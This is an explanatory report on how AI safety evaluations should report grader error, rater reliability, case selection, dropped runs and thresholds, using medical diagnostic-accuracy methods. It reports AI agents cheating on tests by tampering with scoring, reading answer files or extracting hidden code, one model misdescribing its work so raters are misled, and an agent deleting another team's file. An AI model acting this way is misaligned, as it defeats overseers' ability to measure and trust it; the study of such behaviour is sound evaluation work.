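A margin of error that reflects only the number of test outputs ignores the uncertainty about the grader. Lee and colleagues combine both. With *o* for the observed rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *n* for the number of outputs the grader scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the numbers of human-labeled negatives and positives:

variance = [*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

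The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty from the test outputs, from the specificity estimate and from the sensitivity estimate. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust each proportion slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

Ignoring those adjustments, and assuming 100 labeled positives, the margins for the example are as follows.

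| Outputs scored by the grader | Human-labeled negatives | Margin around the corrected rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | ±2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | ±0.8 points |

Running the test on ten times as many outputs hardly helps if people have labeled only 200 harmless ones. Most of the labels should go to harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb gives about 15 harmless outputs for each harmful one here. Minimizing the variance directly gives about 46, because the rule uses the observed rate of harmful outputs instead of the true rate, which is much lower.

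Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They found that an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as it should.

It may still be better to skip the grader and have people label a random sample. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which each approach is more precise for the same number of human labels. By their condition, direct labeling is more precise in the example. Even with unlimited graded outputs, the correction would need more than two and a half times as many human labels to reach the same precision. Using the grader would be more precise only if its specificity exceeded about 99.3%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven AI graders that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to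 beat direct human labeling.

The method assumes that each output falls into one of two categories, that the human labels are correct, and that the grader does better than chance. It also assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the human-labeled sample as in the test. The sample may contain a larger share of harmful outputs than the test does, so evaluators can add harmful examples to measure sensitivity. But those examples must be neither easier nor harder to recognize than the harmful outputs in the test. Lee and colleagues argue that sensitivity and specificity will be the same because evaluators use the same grader and instructions in both places, but this argument is weak if the outputs themselves differ.

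### Graders on unfamiliar outputs

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a grader's error rates change with the outputs it grades. Both used prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialized safety graders with human labels on outputs from four models. Half of the outputs were harmful by design, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was in the mid-50s. With the same kind of prompt, one grader scored 45% on one model's outputs and 58% on another's. Such graders had agreed closely with people in earlier checks, but those checks used more ordinary outputs.

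A different threshold would not have solved the problem. The probability that one grader would score a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% on one model's outputs, depending on the type of prompt. Combining graders did not help much either, because sometimes almost all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

These figures probably exaggerate how poor the graders are in general use. People labeled only outputs that a separate grader had already flagged, so the comparison excluded most of the obvious refusals. The four graders are also small or old by current standards.

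In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight AI models used the same instructions to grade the same 900 responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share they marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. A developer could therefore change the headline result by a factor of almost 25 by switching graders, without testing the model again. The three lowest figures came from small models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but the other five graders still differed by a factor of 2.0.

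One of the small graders classified none of 900 responses from another model as compliant. The table compares its verdicts with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi used as the reference.

| Verdict | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 644 | 720 |
| Evasion | 121 | 180 |
| Compliance | 128 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 7 | 0 |

The two graders agreed on 78% of the responses, but a grader that answered "refusal" every time would have agreed with the reference on 72%. The agreement rate alone doesn't show that this grader missed every case of compliance the reference found. Listing how many outputs the grader put in each category would reveal the problem with no extra work.

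The reference is not ground truth either, so these results show how far graders disagree but not which one is right. Bin Safi also found that the instructions mattered as much as some differences between graders. After one grader's first pass, decisions about how to treat borderline responses and reconcile its sessions raised the share of the same responses classified as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%.

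### When the correction makes a comparison worse

If a grader's errors depend on which model it is grading, applying the same correction to every model can be worse than applying none. Fiedler (2026) demonstrated this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions, and a third model graded them. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

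| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler traces the problem to Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. This grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, a value of 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

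PPI++ starts from the rate of positives in the human-labeled sample, then adjusts it by comparing the grader's verdicts on the sample with its verdicts on the whole test. If the grader is poor, the method gives its verdicts little weight and relies on the human labels. It was the only method in the table to get the direction of the difference right, but its interval missed the true value.

Fiedler prefers PPI++, while Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen, because they worry about different failures. PPI++ becomes biased if the share of harmful outputs differs between the labeled sample and the test, and Rogan-Gladen becomes biased if the grader's error rates differ between them. When comparing models, having humans label a random sample of each model's outputs would avoid the first problem and reveal the second, which seems worth the extra labeling.

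A check for differing error rates will not always catch them. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When the grader looks unreliable, Fiedler advises weakening the claim and not picking a method because it gives the most welcome result.

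### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models.

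The tracker's front page gives no sensitivity or specificity for the grader, so the table below applies the correction with two hypothetical graders, each with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Model | Reported rate | Corrected, if specificity is 99.5% | Corrected, if specificity is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.3% | −1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
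| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 69.6% | 69.1% |

The published rates limit how high the grader's error rates could be. A grader that wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs could hardly have produced a rate of 0.8%, so this grader's specificity on GPT-6.2 Astra's runs must be about 99.2% or higher, allowing for chance. A grader that caught only half of all cheating could not have produced a rate of 62.8% unless it also flagged many honest runs. If the grader's error rates are the same for every model, it rarely flags honest runs, so its sensitivity is at least about 63%.

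In that case the ranking also holds, because the correction never changes the order. Ratios are much less reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash's reported rate is about 80 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, but if the grader's specificity were 99.5%, the true ratio would be about 200.

Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. If specificity were 99.5% on Claude Fable 5.2's runs and 95% on Gemini 4 Neon's, their corrected rates would be 4.0% and 3.5%, and their order would reverse. No believable difference in grading could reverse the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. So readers who know nothing about the grader can trust the broad pattern, but not the order of models a few points apart.

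The grader's accuracy also depends on the kind of cheating it has to recognize. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using, which a program can detect with near certainty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat that leave a trace a program can find. Results from such a test would need much less correction for grader error, though the test may miss forms of cheating for which the designers did not plant opportunities.

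Cheating also creates errors in tests of ability, where a positive result means the model completed the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs of cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction not to cheat, models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. A program that checked only the final answer would judge every answer correctly, but as a test of whether the model had solved the task legitimately, it would have a specificity of about 79%, because it would pass about 15 of every 74 runs in which the model had not.

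Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US standards agency, which used an AI tool to search its logs from the same benchmark and found cheating in 0.3% of them. Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of successful runs and NIST's 0.3% is a share of all logs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The models and conditions may also have differed. Without the error rates of both audits, readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the search.

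### Human graders

Any estimate of a grader's accuracy depends on the people who labeled the sample, and they need the right expertise for what they are judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 2,370 outputs labeled by the researchers and another 4,272 labeled by contractors. The contractors had to pass a ten-example quiz, and when the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments, they agreed on 95%. This was enough training to judge whether the model had tried to comply, which was all the raters were asked. An output counted as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. Judging whether instructions would work takes a specialist, so a report should state which question the raters answered.

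Agreement between raters shows how clear the question was. Bin Safi had four people who did not know the study's hypotheses label samples of the responses. Pairs of raters agreed on 85% of 40 responses from one set (a kappa of 0.80) and 79% of 38 from the other (0.70). With so few responses, the first kappa could plausibly be from about 0.65 to 0.95. For the same sample of the first set, compliance was 27.1% by the human raters' labels and 16.5% by the reference grader's. That sample was equivalent to only 59 random responses, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

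Experts disagree even more about harder questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark kept only judgments they were strongly confident in. Even so, human researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time, so an AI grader that matched 77% of these labels would do as well as a person. Discussion can also make labels look more certain than they were, so evaluators should measure agreement before the raters confer.

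A model can mislead the raters judging it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs in which a grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first, because the model's account of its work looked honest. A closer reading showed that the model had described its solutions inaccurately and that the grader was right. Human labels based on that first impression would have counted true positives as false positives.

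Raters who can see the automated grader's verdict may lean toward it, as doctors may lean toward an index test result. Raters who know which model they are rating may be more lenient if they trust its developer. The AI equivalent of STARD's item on blinding is to report whether raters could see the grader's verdict, the model's name and the result the evaluators expected.

One objection to this approach is that fallible labels cannot measure a grader's accuracy. The problem is most serious when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and the automated grader is perfect. Human raters also recognize all 10, but they wrongly label 2% of the harmless outputs, or about 20, as harmful. Measured against their labels, the grader appears to catch only 10 of 30 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 33%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then raise the grader's correct estimate of the harm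 rate, 1%, to the raters' incorrect 3%.

The correction therefore recovers what the human raters would have said about all the outputs, which may differ from the truth. The result can still be useful, because people can explain and defend the standard they applied. Having several raters label each output, with an expert to settle disagreements, reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the raters all share. Lee and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that raters either agree or settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.

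Using a stronger AI model as the reference has the same limitation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which Claude judges its own conversations for signs of misuse. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% is sensitivity relative to that classifier, so misuse that both systems missed does not lower it. The paper states what the method was compared with, so readers can interpret the figure correctly.

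### Checking only the flagged outputs

To save time, evaluators often have people check only the outputs that the grader flagged. This was the design of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because most unflagged outputs were refusals and labeling them would have used up the budget. By its counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but also notes that harmless ratings were the most common.)

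Reviewing only the flagged outputs shows how many flags are correct, but not how many harmful outputs the grader missed. In the example of 10,000 outputs, people would review the 288 flagged ones and find 90 that are harmful. The other 10 harmful outputs would be among the 9,712 that nobody reviewed. If the evaluators calculated sensitivity from the reviewed outputs alone, they would get 100%, because the grader had flagged every harmful output they knew about. Specificity would be 0%, because every harmless output they had reviewed was a false alarm. A similar bias arises in medicine when only patients with a positive index test receive the reference standard.

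Reviewing some unflagged outputs as well removes the bias, but the estimate can be very imprecise. Suppose people also check a random 500 of the 9,712 unflagged outputs. Most of the time they will find no harmful ones and estimate the sensitivity at 100%, when it is actually 90%. If they find one, it stands for about 19 in the whole group, and the estimate drops to 82%.

Checking only the flagged outputs is still a good way to establish a minimum. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied reported success rates by the share of flags that were correct, and some attack methods then looked much less effective. In the example, this gives 2.88% × 90/288 = 0.9%, close to the true rate of 1%. The method also doesn't require knowing specificity to within a fraction of a point. But the result leaves out everything the grader missed, so evaluators should call it a lower bound. Llama 3.1 8B, a grader in Bin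 Safi's study, missed nearly all of the compliance that the reference found, and a lower bound from a grader like that would be almost worthless as evidence of safety.

### What to report

Fiedler proposes seven items for reports to include, and Bin Safi proposes eight. The table combines the main ones with STARD's items on the reference standard. STREAM already covers whether anyone compared an automated grader with people, so the largest additions are the error counts and how evaluators chose the human-labeled sample.

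| Item | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Grader | The exact model and version, or the number and expertise of the people, with the full grading instructions |
| Positive result | What counts as harmful, successful or cheating, and any change to the definition after grading began |
| Repeatability | How many times the grader judged each output, and how often its verdicts differed |
| Verdicts | The number of outputs in every category, including unclear ones |
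| Human-labeled sample | Its size, which models and tests it came from, and whether evaluators drew it at random, added harmful examples or included only flagged outputs |
| Human raters | Their expertise, what they could see, how often they agreed before discussion, and who settled disagreements |
| Grader errors | A two-by-two table of the grader's verdicts against the human labels, separately for each model in a comparison |
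| Rates | The uncorrected and corrected rates, the method of correction, and a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the grader |
| Review for cheating | How evaluators searched the runs, and how accurate that search was |

NIST suggests that evaluators who cannot publish their transcripts should describe how they checked those transcripts for cheating. If nobody measured the grader's errors, the developer should write "not measured" in place of the two-by-two table and give only the uncorrected rate.

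## What should a report say about how cases were chosen and which results were dropped?

Developers should report where their test cases came from, how they selected them, and what happened to every run they started, including those they left out of the score. Medical researchers have measured how much patient selection can inflate a test's apparent accuracy. In AI evaluations, decisions about refusals and shortcuts alone can raise a success rate from 17% to 30%.

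### How the choice of patients affects accuracy

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the New England Journal of Medicine that studying too narrow a range of sick and healthy people can make a test look better than it is, both at ruling a disease in and at ruling it out. They gave two examples of tests that disappointed after early optimism, the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Severe cases usually raise sensitivity, as in exercise tests for heart disease. Healthy volunteers raise specificity because they rarely have the other illnesses that cause false alarms.

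Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, estimated the size of the effect from 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared studies that had a particular weakness with studies of the same test that did not, using a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity:

diagnostic odds ratio = *Se* / (1 − *Se*) × *Sp* / (1 − *Sp*)

In studies that compared people known to have the disease with a separate control group, the diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a ratio of 16 (4 × 4). Tripling that gives 48, the ratio of a test with a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%.

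Researchers who repeated the analysis on 487 other studies found an even larger effect. The ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, but only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The evidence was better for two milder problems. The ratio was 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enroll eligible patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high in studies that collected data retrospectively.

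Selection can also make a test look worse. The ratio was half as high when researchers selected patients by referral for the test rather than by symptoms, possibly because doctors skip the test for the most obvious cases, which leaves the difficult ones. Readers therefore can't correct for selection by assuming that every published figure is too high.

Lijmer and colleagues also found that studies that did not describe their patients reported ratios 1.4 times as high as the others (1.1 to 1.7). Leaving out a description cannot change a test's accuracy, so these studies probably had other weaknesses.

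### Describing the test cases

The mix of cases can change a model's headline result, just as an unrepresentative human-labeled sample can make a grader look better than it is. Yu and colleagues report how often Claude 3 Haiku refused four kinds of harmful request on one benchmark and how common each kind was in a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Kind of request | Share not refused | Share of real conversations |
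|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% |

With equal numbers of each kind, the model would fail to refuse 10.4% of the requests. With the same mix as in the real conversations, it would fail to refuse 15.4%, even though it behaves the same way on each kind. An equal mix is reasonable for a developer who cares about rare but serious harms, but readers need the number of requests of each kind to tell which mix the developer used.

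STARD's items on patients translate into questions about cases fairly directly.

| What STARD covers | What an AI developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Who was eligible | What qualified a case for the test, and why evaluators rejected others |
| Where and how researchers found patients | Who wrote the cases, what they based them on, and whether the cases are public |
| Consecutive, random or convenience sample | Whether evaluators used every case, a random subset or cases they picked |
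| Setting and dates | How the cases differ from real use, and whether they became public before the model's training data ends |
| Patients' characteristics and severity of disease | The number of cases by subject, format and difficulty |

Sampling deserves more attention than it gets in STREAM, which includes the number of questions but not how evaluators chose them. Suppose evaluators run 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions to save money. A random 100 would give a fair estimate of the full score. The 100 that earlier models got wrong would make a new model look weaker, and the 100 easiest to grade might make it look stronger. If the report gives only the number of questions, readers can't tell which of these samples the evaluators used.

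Evaluators can also bias a result by adjusting their prompts on the same cases they use for the final score, which is the overfitting problem that TRIPOD addresses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the cases into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With a benchmark of 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would then count toward the final score, so a developer should report that number as well as the total.

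Developers can also select among whole tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have tried several variants of a model in ways that overfit particular capability benchmarks, and worry that similar practices could spread to safety testing. A list of every evaluation the developer ran, including unpublished ones, would help readers notice such selection.

### How the cases differ from real use

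The nonprofit evaluator METR gives an unusually full account of its test cases. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

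Real work is often messier than the test tasks, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. It therefore warns that a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to each task, so these times are closer to what a new hire would need.

The choice of tasks can affect which weaknesses an evaluation finds. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a broader set of tasks. This set included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models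 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests limited to work that a program can check would have missed both weaknesses.

The International Network's guidance warns that automated grading can push evaluators toward tasks that are easy for a machine to score. Few outside readers would guess that this had shaped the list of tasks, so a report should disclose which kinds of task the evaluators left out because they were hard to score automatically.

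### Whether the model has seen the cases

If 20% of the questions had leaked into the training data and the model answered all of those correctly, a true success rate of 50% would appear as 60%. An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test.

Whether leaked test items make a model look more or less dangerous depends on the kind of evaluation. In a test of dangerous knowledge, leaked answers make the model look more dangerous, which at least errs on the side of caution. In a test of refusals, a model trained on the exact harmful requests being tested may look safer than it would with new ones. A developer who wants to show that safeguards work therefore has more reason to rule out leaks.

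OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. A model that can't reproduce them may still have seen the task. Randomly splitting one pool of questions into a public half and a private half gives stronger evidence. If a model scored 70% on 200 public questions and 55% on 200 private ones, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

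### A flow diagram for evaluation runs

AI evaluations need an equivalent of STARD's flow diagram that follows runs instead of patients, because a run can be restarted or rescored before its result is counted. METR starts six runs of each task, about 1,000 in total, and often has to restart some because the infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. AI models, keyword searches and people then flag runs that may have exploited a shortcut, and several reviewers check the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

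Suppose evaluators start 1,000 runs to test whether a model can break into computer systems. The table follows each run to its outcome.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 1,000 |
| Broken: the test environment failed | 50 |
| Refused: the model declined the task | 150 |
| Scored | 800 |
| Of those scored: failed | 560 |
| Of those scored: succeeded as intended | 160 |
| Of those scored: succeeded by exploiting a shortcut | 80 |

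A shortcut might be a file in the test environment that contains the answer. Even if everyone agrees to drop the 50 broken runs, evaluators still have to decide what to do with the refusals and shortcuts, and each combination of choices gives a different success rate.

| Successes gained through a shortcut | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as successes | 240/800 = 30% | 240/950 = 25% |
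| Left out | 160/720 = 22% | 160/870 = 18% |
| Counted as failures | 160/800 = 20% | 160/950 = 17% |

Each of these rules can be defended for some purpose. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when estimating how often an ordinary user would get the task done, but it is misleading when judging whether the model has the ability, because someone may find a way around the refusals. It can also make a new model appear less capable when it only refuses more often. Suppose the next model is equally able but refuses 300 of the 950 working runs. If it still succeeds as intended in 20% of the remaining 650, the rate in the bottom right corner falls from 17% to 14%.

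Leaving refusals out assumes the model would have done about as well on the refused tasks as on the others. It may have refused the most dangerous tasks, where its success rate could be higher or lower. If it had succeeded on all 150 refused tasks, its success rate without shortcuts would be 310/950, or 33%, higher than any figure in the table. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability should report this upper limit. Repeating the refused tasks with the safeguards turned off would be better still. McCaslin and colleagues criticize companies that publish results only for models with safeguards in place, since those models may be more dangerous once somebody gets around the safeguards.

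A model that took a shortcut by reading the answer file has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded without the file. Counting these runs as failures therefore tends to underestimate its ability, while leaving them out may remove most of the evidence about particular tasks. If they have time, evaluators can avoid this choice by removing the shortcut and rerunning the task. An evaluation of whether a model follows its instructions, however, should count all 80 runs as bad behavior.

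Broken runs are safe to drop only if the faults had nothing to do with the task or the model. Runs of longer tasks may break more often because there is more time for something to go wrong, and dropping those runs would leave an easier test. Sometimes the model crashes the environment. Counting all 50 broken runs as failures, along with the refusals and shortcuts, would lower the rate to 16%. The difference is small here, but it would be much larger if a quarter of the runs had broken.

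Evaluators can also bias the results by checking only some runs for problems. If they check only failed runs for broken tasks, every correction will raise the model's score, while if they check only successful runs for shortcuts, every correction will lower it. The report should state which runs people or programs examined, and whether the evaluators wrote the exclusion rules before seeing the scores.

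Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Begg and McNeil (1988) listed the omission of uninterpretable tests as a source of bias in studies of medical scans. The later analysis of 487 diagnostic studies could not estimate the effect because fewer than half of the studies reported uninterpretable results and fewer than half reported dropouts. A flow diagram takes an AI developer very little work compared with a medical researcher, because the software that runs the test can record each outcome automatically. With the seven counts in the example, readers could calculate all six success rates.

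### What shortcuts did to METR's estimates

METR's test of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, shows how much discounting results can change an estimate. According to OpenAI's playbook, the initial scores implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting the task or its scoring, and discounting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled roughly every four months, so the revision equals a little more than four months of progress.

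The estimate for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended even more on the rule. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
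| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Decisions about a handful of runs could therefore change the estimate greatly, and METR already considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

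METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers could not have seen how much this precise-looking number depended on how cheating was treated. Publishing only the 270-hour figure could have caused needless alarm.

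### When publishing the cases would spoil them

Developers have good reason not to publish their test questions, which could end up in training data or help someone cause harm.

But a developer can disclose most of what a reader needs without revealing the questions. It can report who wrote them, how it sampled them, their range of difficulty and the outcome of every run. The objection applies mainly to publishing sample questions or the full set, and there are partial remedies for both.

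For sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the details to an independent organization, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from it in the model report. This helps only if the organization has the time and expertise to examine the cases and its statement explains what it checked. Developers could also publish a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of the private test set, before running the test. Anyone who later gained access to the set could use the hash to confirm that the developer had not changed it, but not to judge the quality of the questions.

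Keeping benchmark questions private makes faulty ones harder to find, because outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's playbook describes broken problems as common enough to be a standard risk, with causes including wrong answers, missing files and unfair scoring. Private questions can also leak, because evaluators have to send them to whichever company runs the model. For its private tasks, METR uses only open-model providers that agree not to retain the data.

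Writing new questions for each model solves leaks, but the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Evaluators can then release the old questions for inspection and run earlier models on the new set. When METR expanded its tasks in early 2026, it ran earlier models on the expanded set so that it could compare old and new models on the same test.

METR also publishes its results data and analysis code, while keeping some tasks private, which let an outsider find a problem with dropped results in the human data. METR sets the length of most tasks by averaging the times of people who completed them, which leaves out those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for the failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version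 of the analysis. Stronger contractors may also have worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but testing this would require more data from METR.

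## What should a report say about thresholds and uncertainty?

A safety score leads to a conclusion only when someone compares it with a threshold. A report should state the threshold, whether the evaluators set it before seeing the results, and how far the score could be off by chance. Company safety frameworks mostly describe their thresholds in words and leave the final decision to judgment, so the model report has to include the numbers.

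### Cut-offs chosen from the data

When a medical test gives a numerical result, authors who follow STARD explain their cut-off for a positive result and state whether they prespecified it or found it by exploring their data. A prespecified cut-off can come from earlier studies, clinical practice or the manufacturer's recommendation, according to *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a similar checklist for a branch of dentistry. To find a cut-off in the data, researchers often try every possible value and keep the one with the highest Youden's J, which combines sensitivity and specificity.

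In any sample, chance makes some cut-offs look better than they are, and a search for the best one tends to pick those. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect in simulations. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, studies of 40 patients that chose the cut-off from their own data estimated both at about 90%. Studies of 200 patients estimated them at 86%. More robust ways of choosing the cut-off reduced the bias, but they did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

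Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire and treated them as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes and chose the best cut-off separately in each sample. Choosing the cut-off this way overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Specificity stayed within 1 point of the true value. Sensitivity was probably affected more because only 10% of the participants had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained about 10 cases, and each one changed sensitivity by about 10 points.

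Small samples are normal in this field. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Of the 172 studies, 76% identified a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using their own.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake with an automated grader that scores each output from 0 to 1. If they choose the cut-off that best matches the human labels and then report accuracy on those same labels, the reported accuracy will be too high. Sensitivity will probably be overestimated most, because harmful outputs are usually scarcer than harmless ones. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the cut-off on half of the labels and measuring accuracy on the other half.

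Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can do more direct damage when the conclusion of the whole evaluation depends on that threshold. Suppose a model scores 57% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the developer then sets the level of concern at 60%. The developer has chosen the conclusion, even though no accuracy figure was inflated, because none was measured. A reader who sees only "below our threshold of 60%" can't tell that the threshold was set after the score was known.

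### Three kinds of threshold

Reports on AI safety use "threshold" for three different things.

| Threshold | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Whether one output counts as harmful or successful | A grader's score of 0.5 or higher |
| Rule-in or rule-out score | Whether the test shows that the model has or lacks a capability | Less than 60% of questions correct |
| Action level | What the company must do | Safeguards required before release |

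A change in the pass mark can affect the other two thresholds. If a developer makes its grader stricter about what counts as a successful attack, the next model will score lower even if it is equally capable, and may fall below the rule-out score and not trigger the action. A report should therefore give all three thresholds and note any that changed since the last model.

The score that rules a capability in can differ from the score that rules it out. For full credit on this STREAM criterion, developers must give the score ranges that would indicate a capability is present or absent, briefly justify them, and state whether they set them before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting where science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level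 skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence for the skill and would lead to further testing.

Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. This threshold works only if the test is easier than the real task or covers the skills that matter most. A model could score below experts on a broad biology test and still be dangerously good at one step of making a weapon.

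### A score close to the threshold

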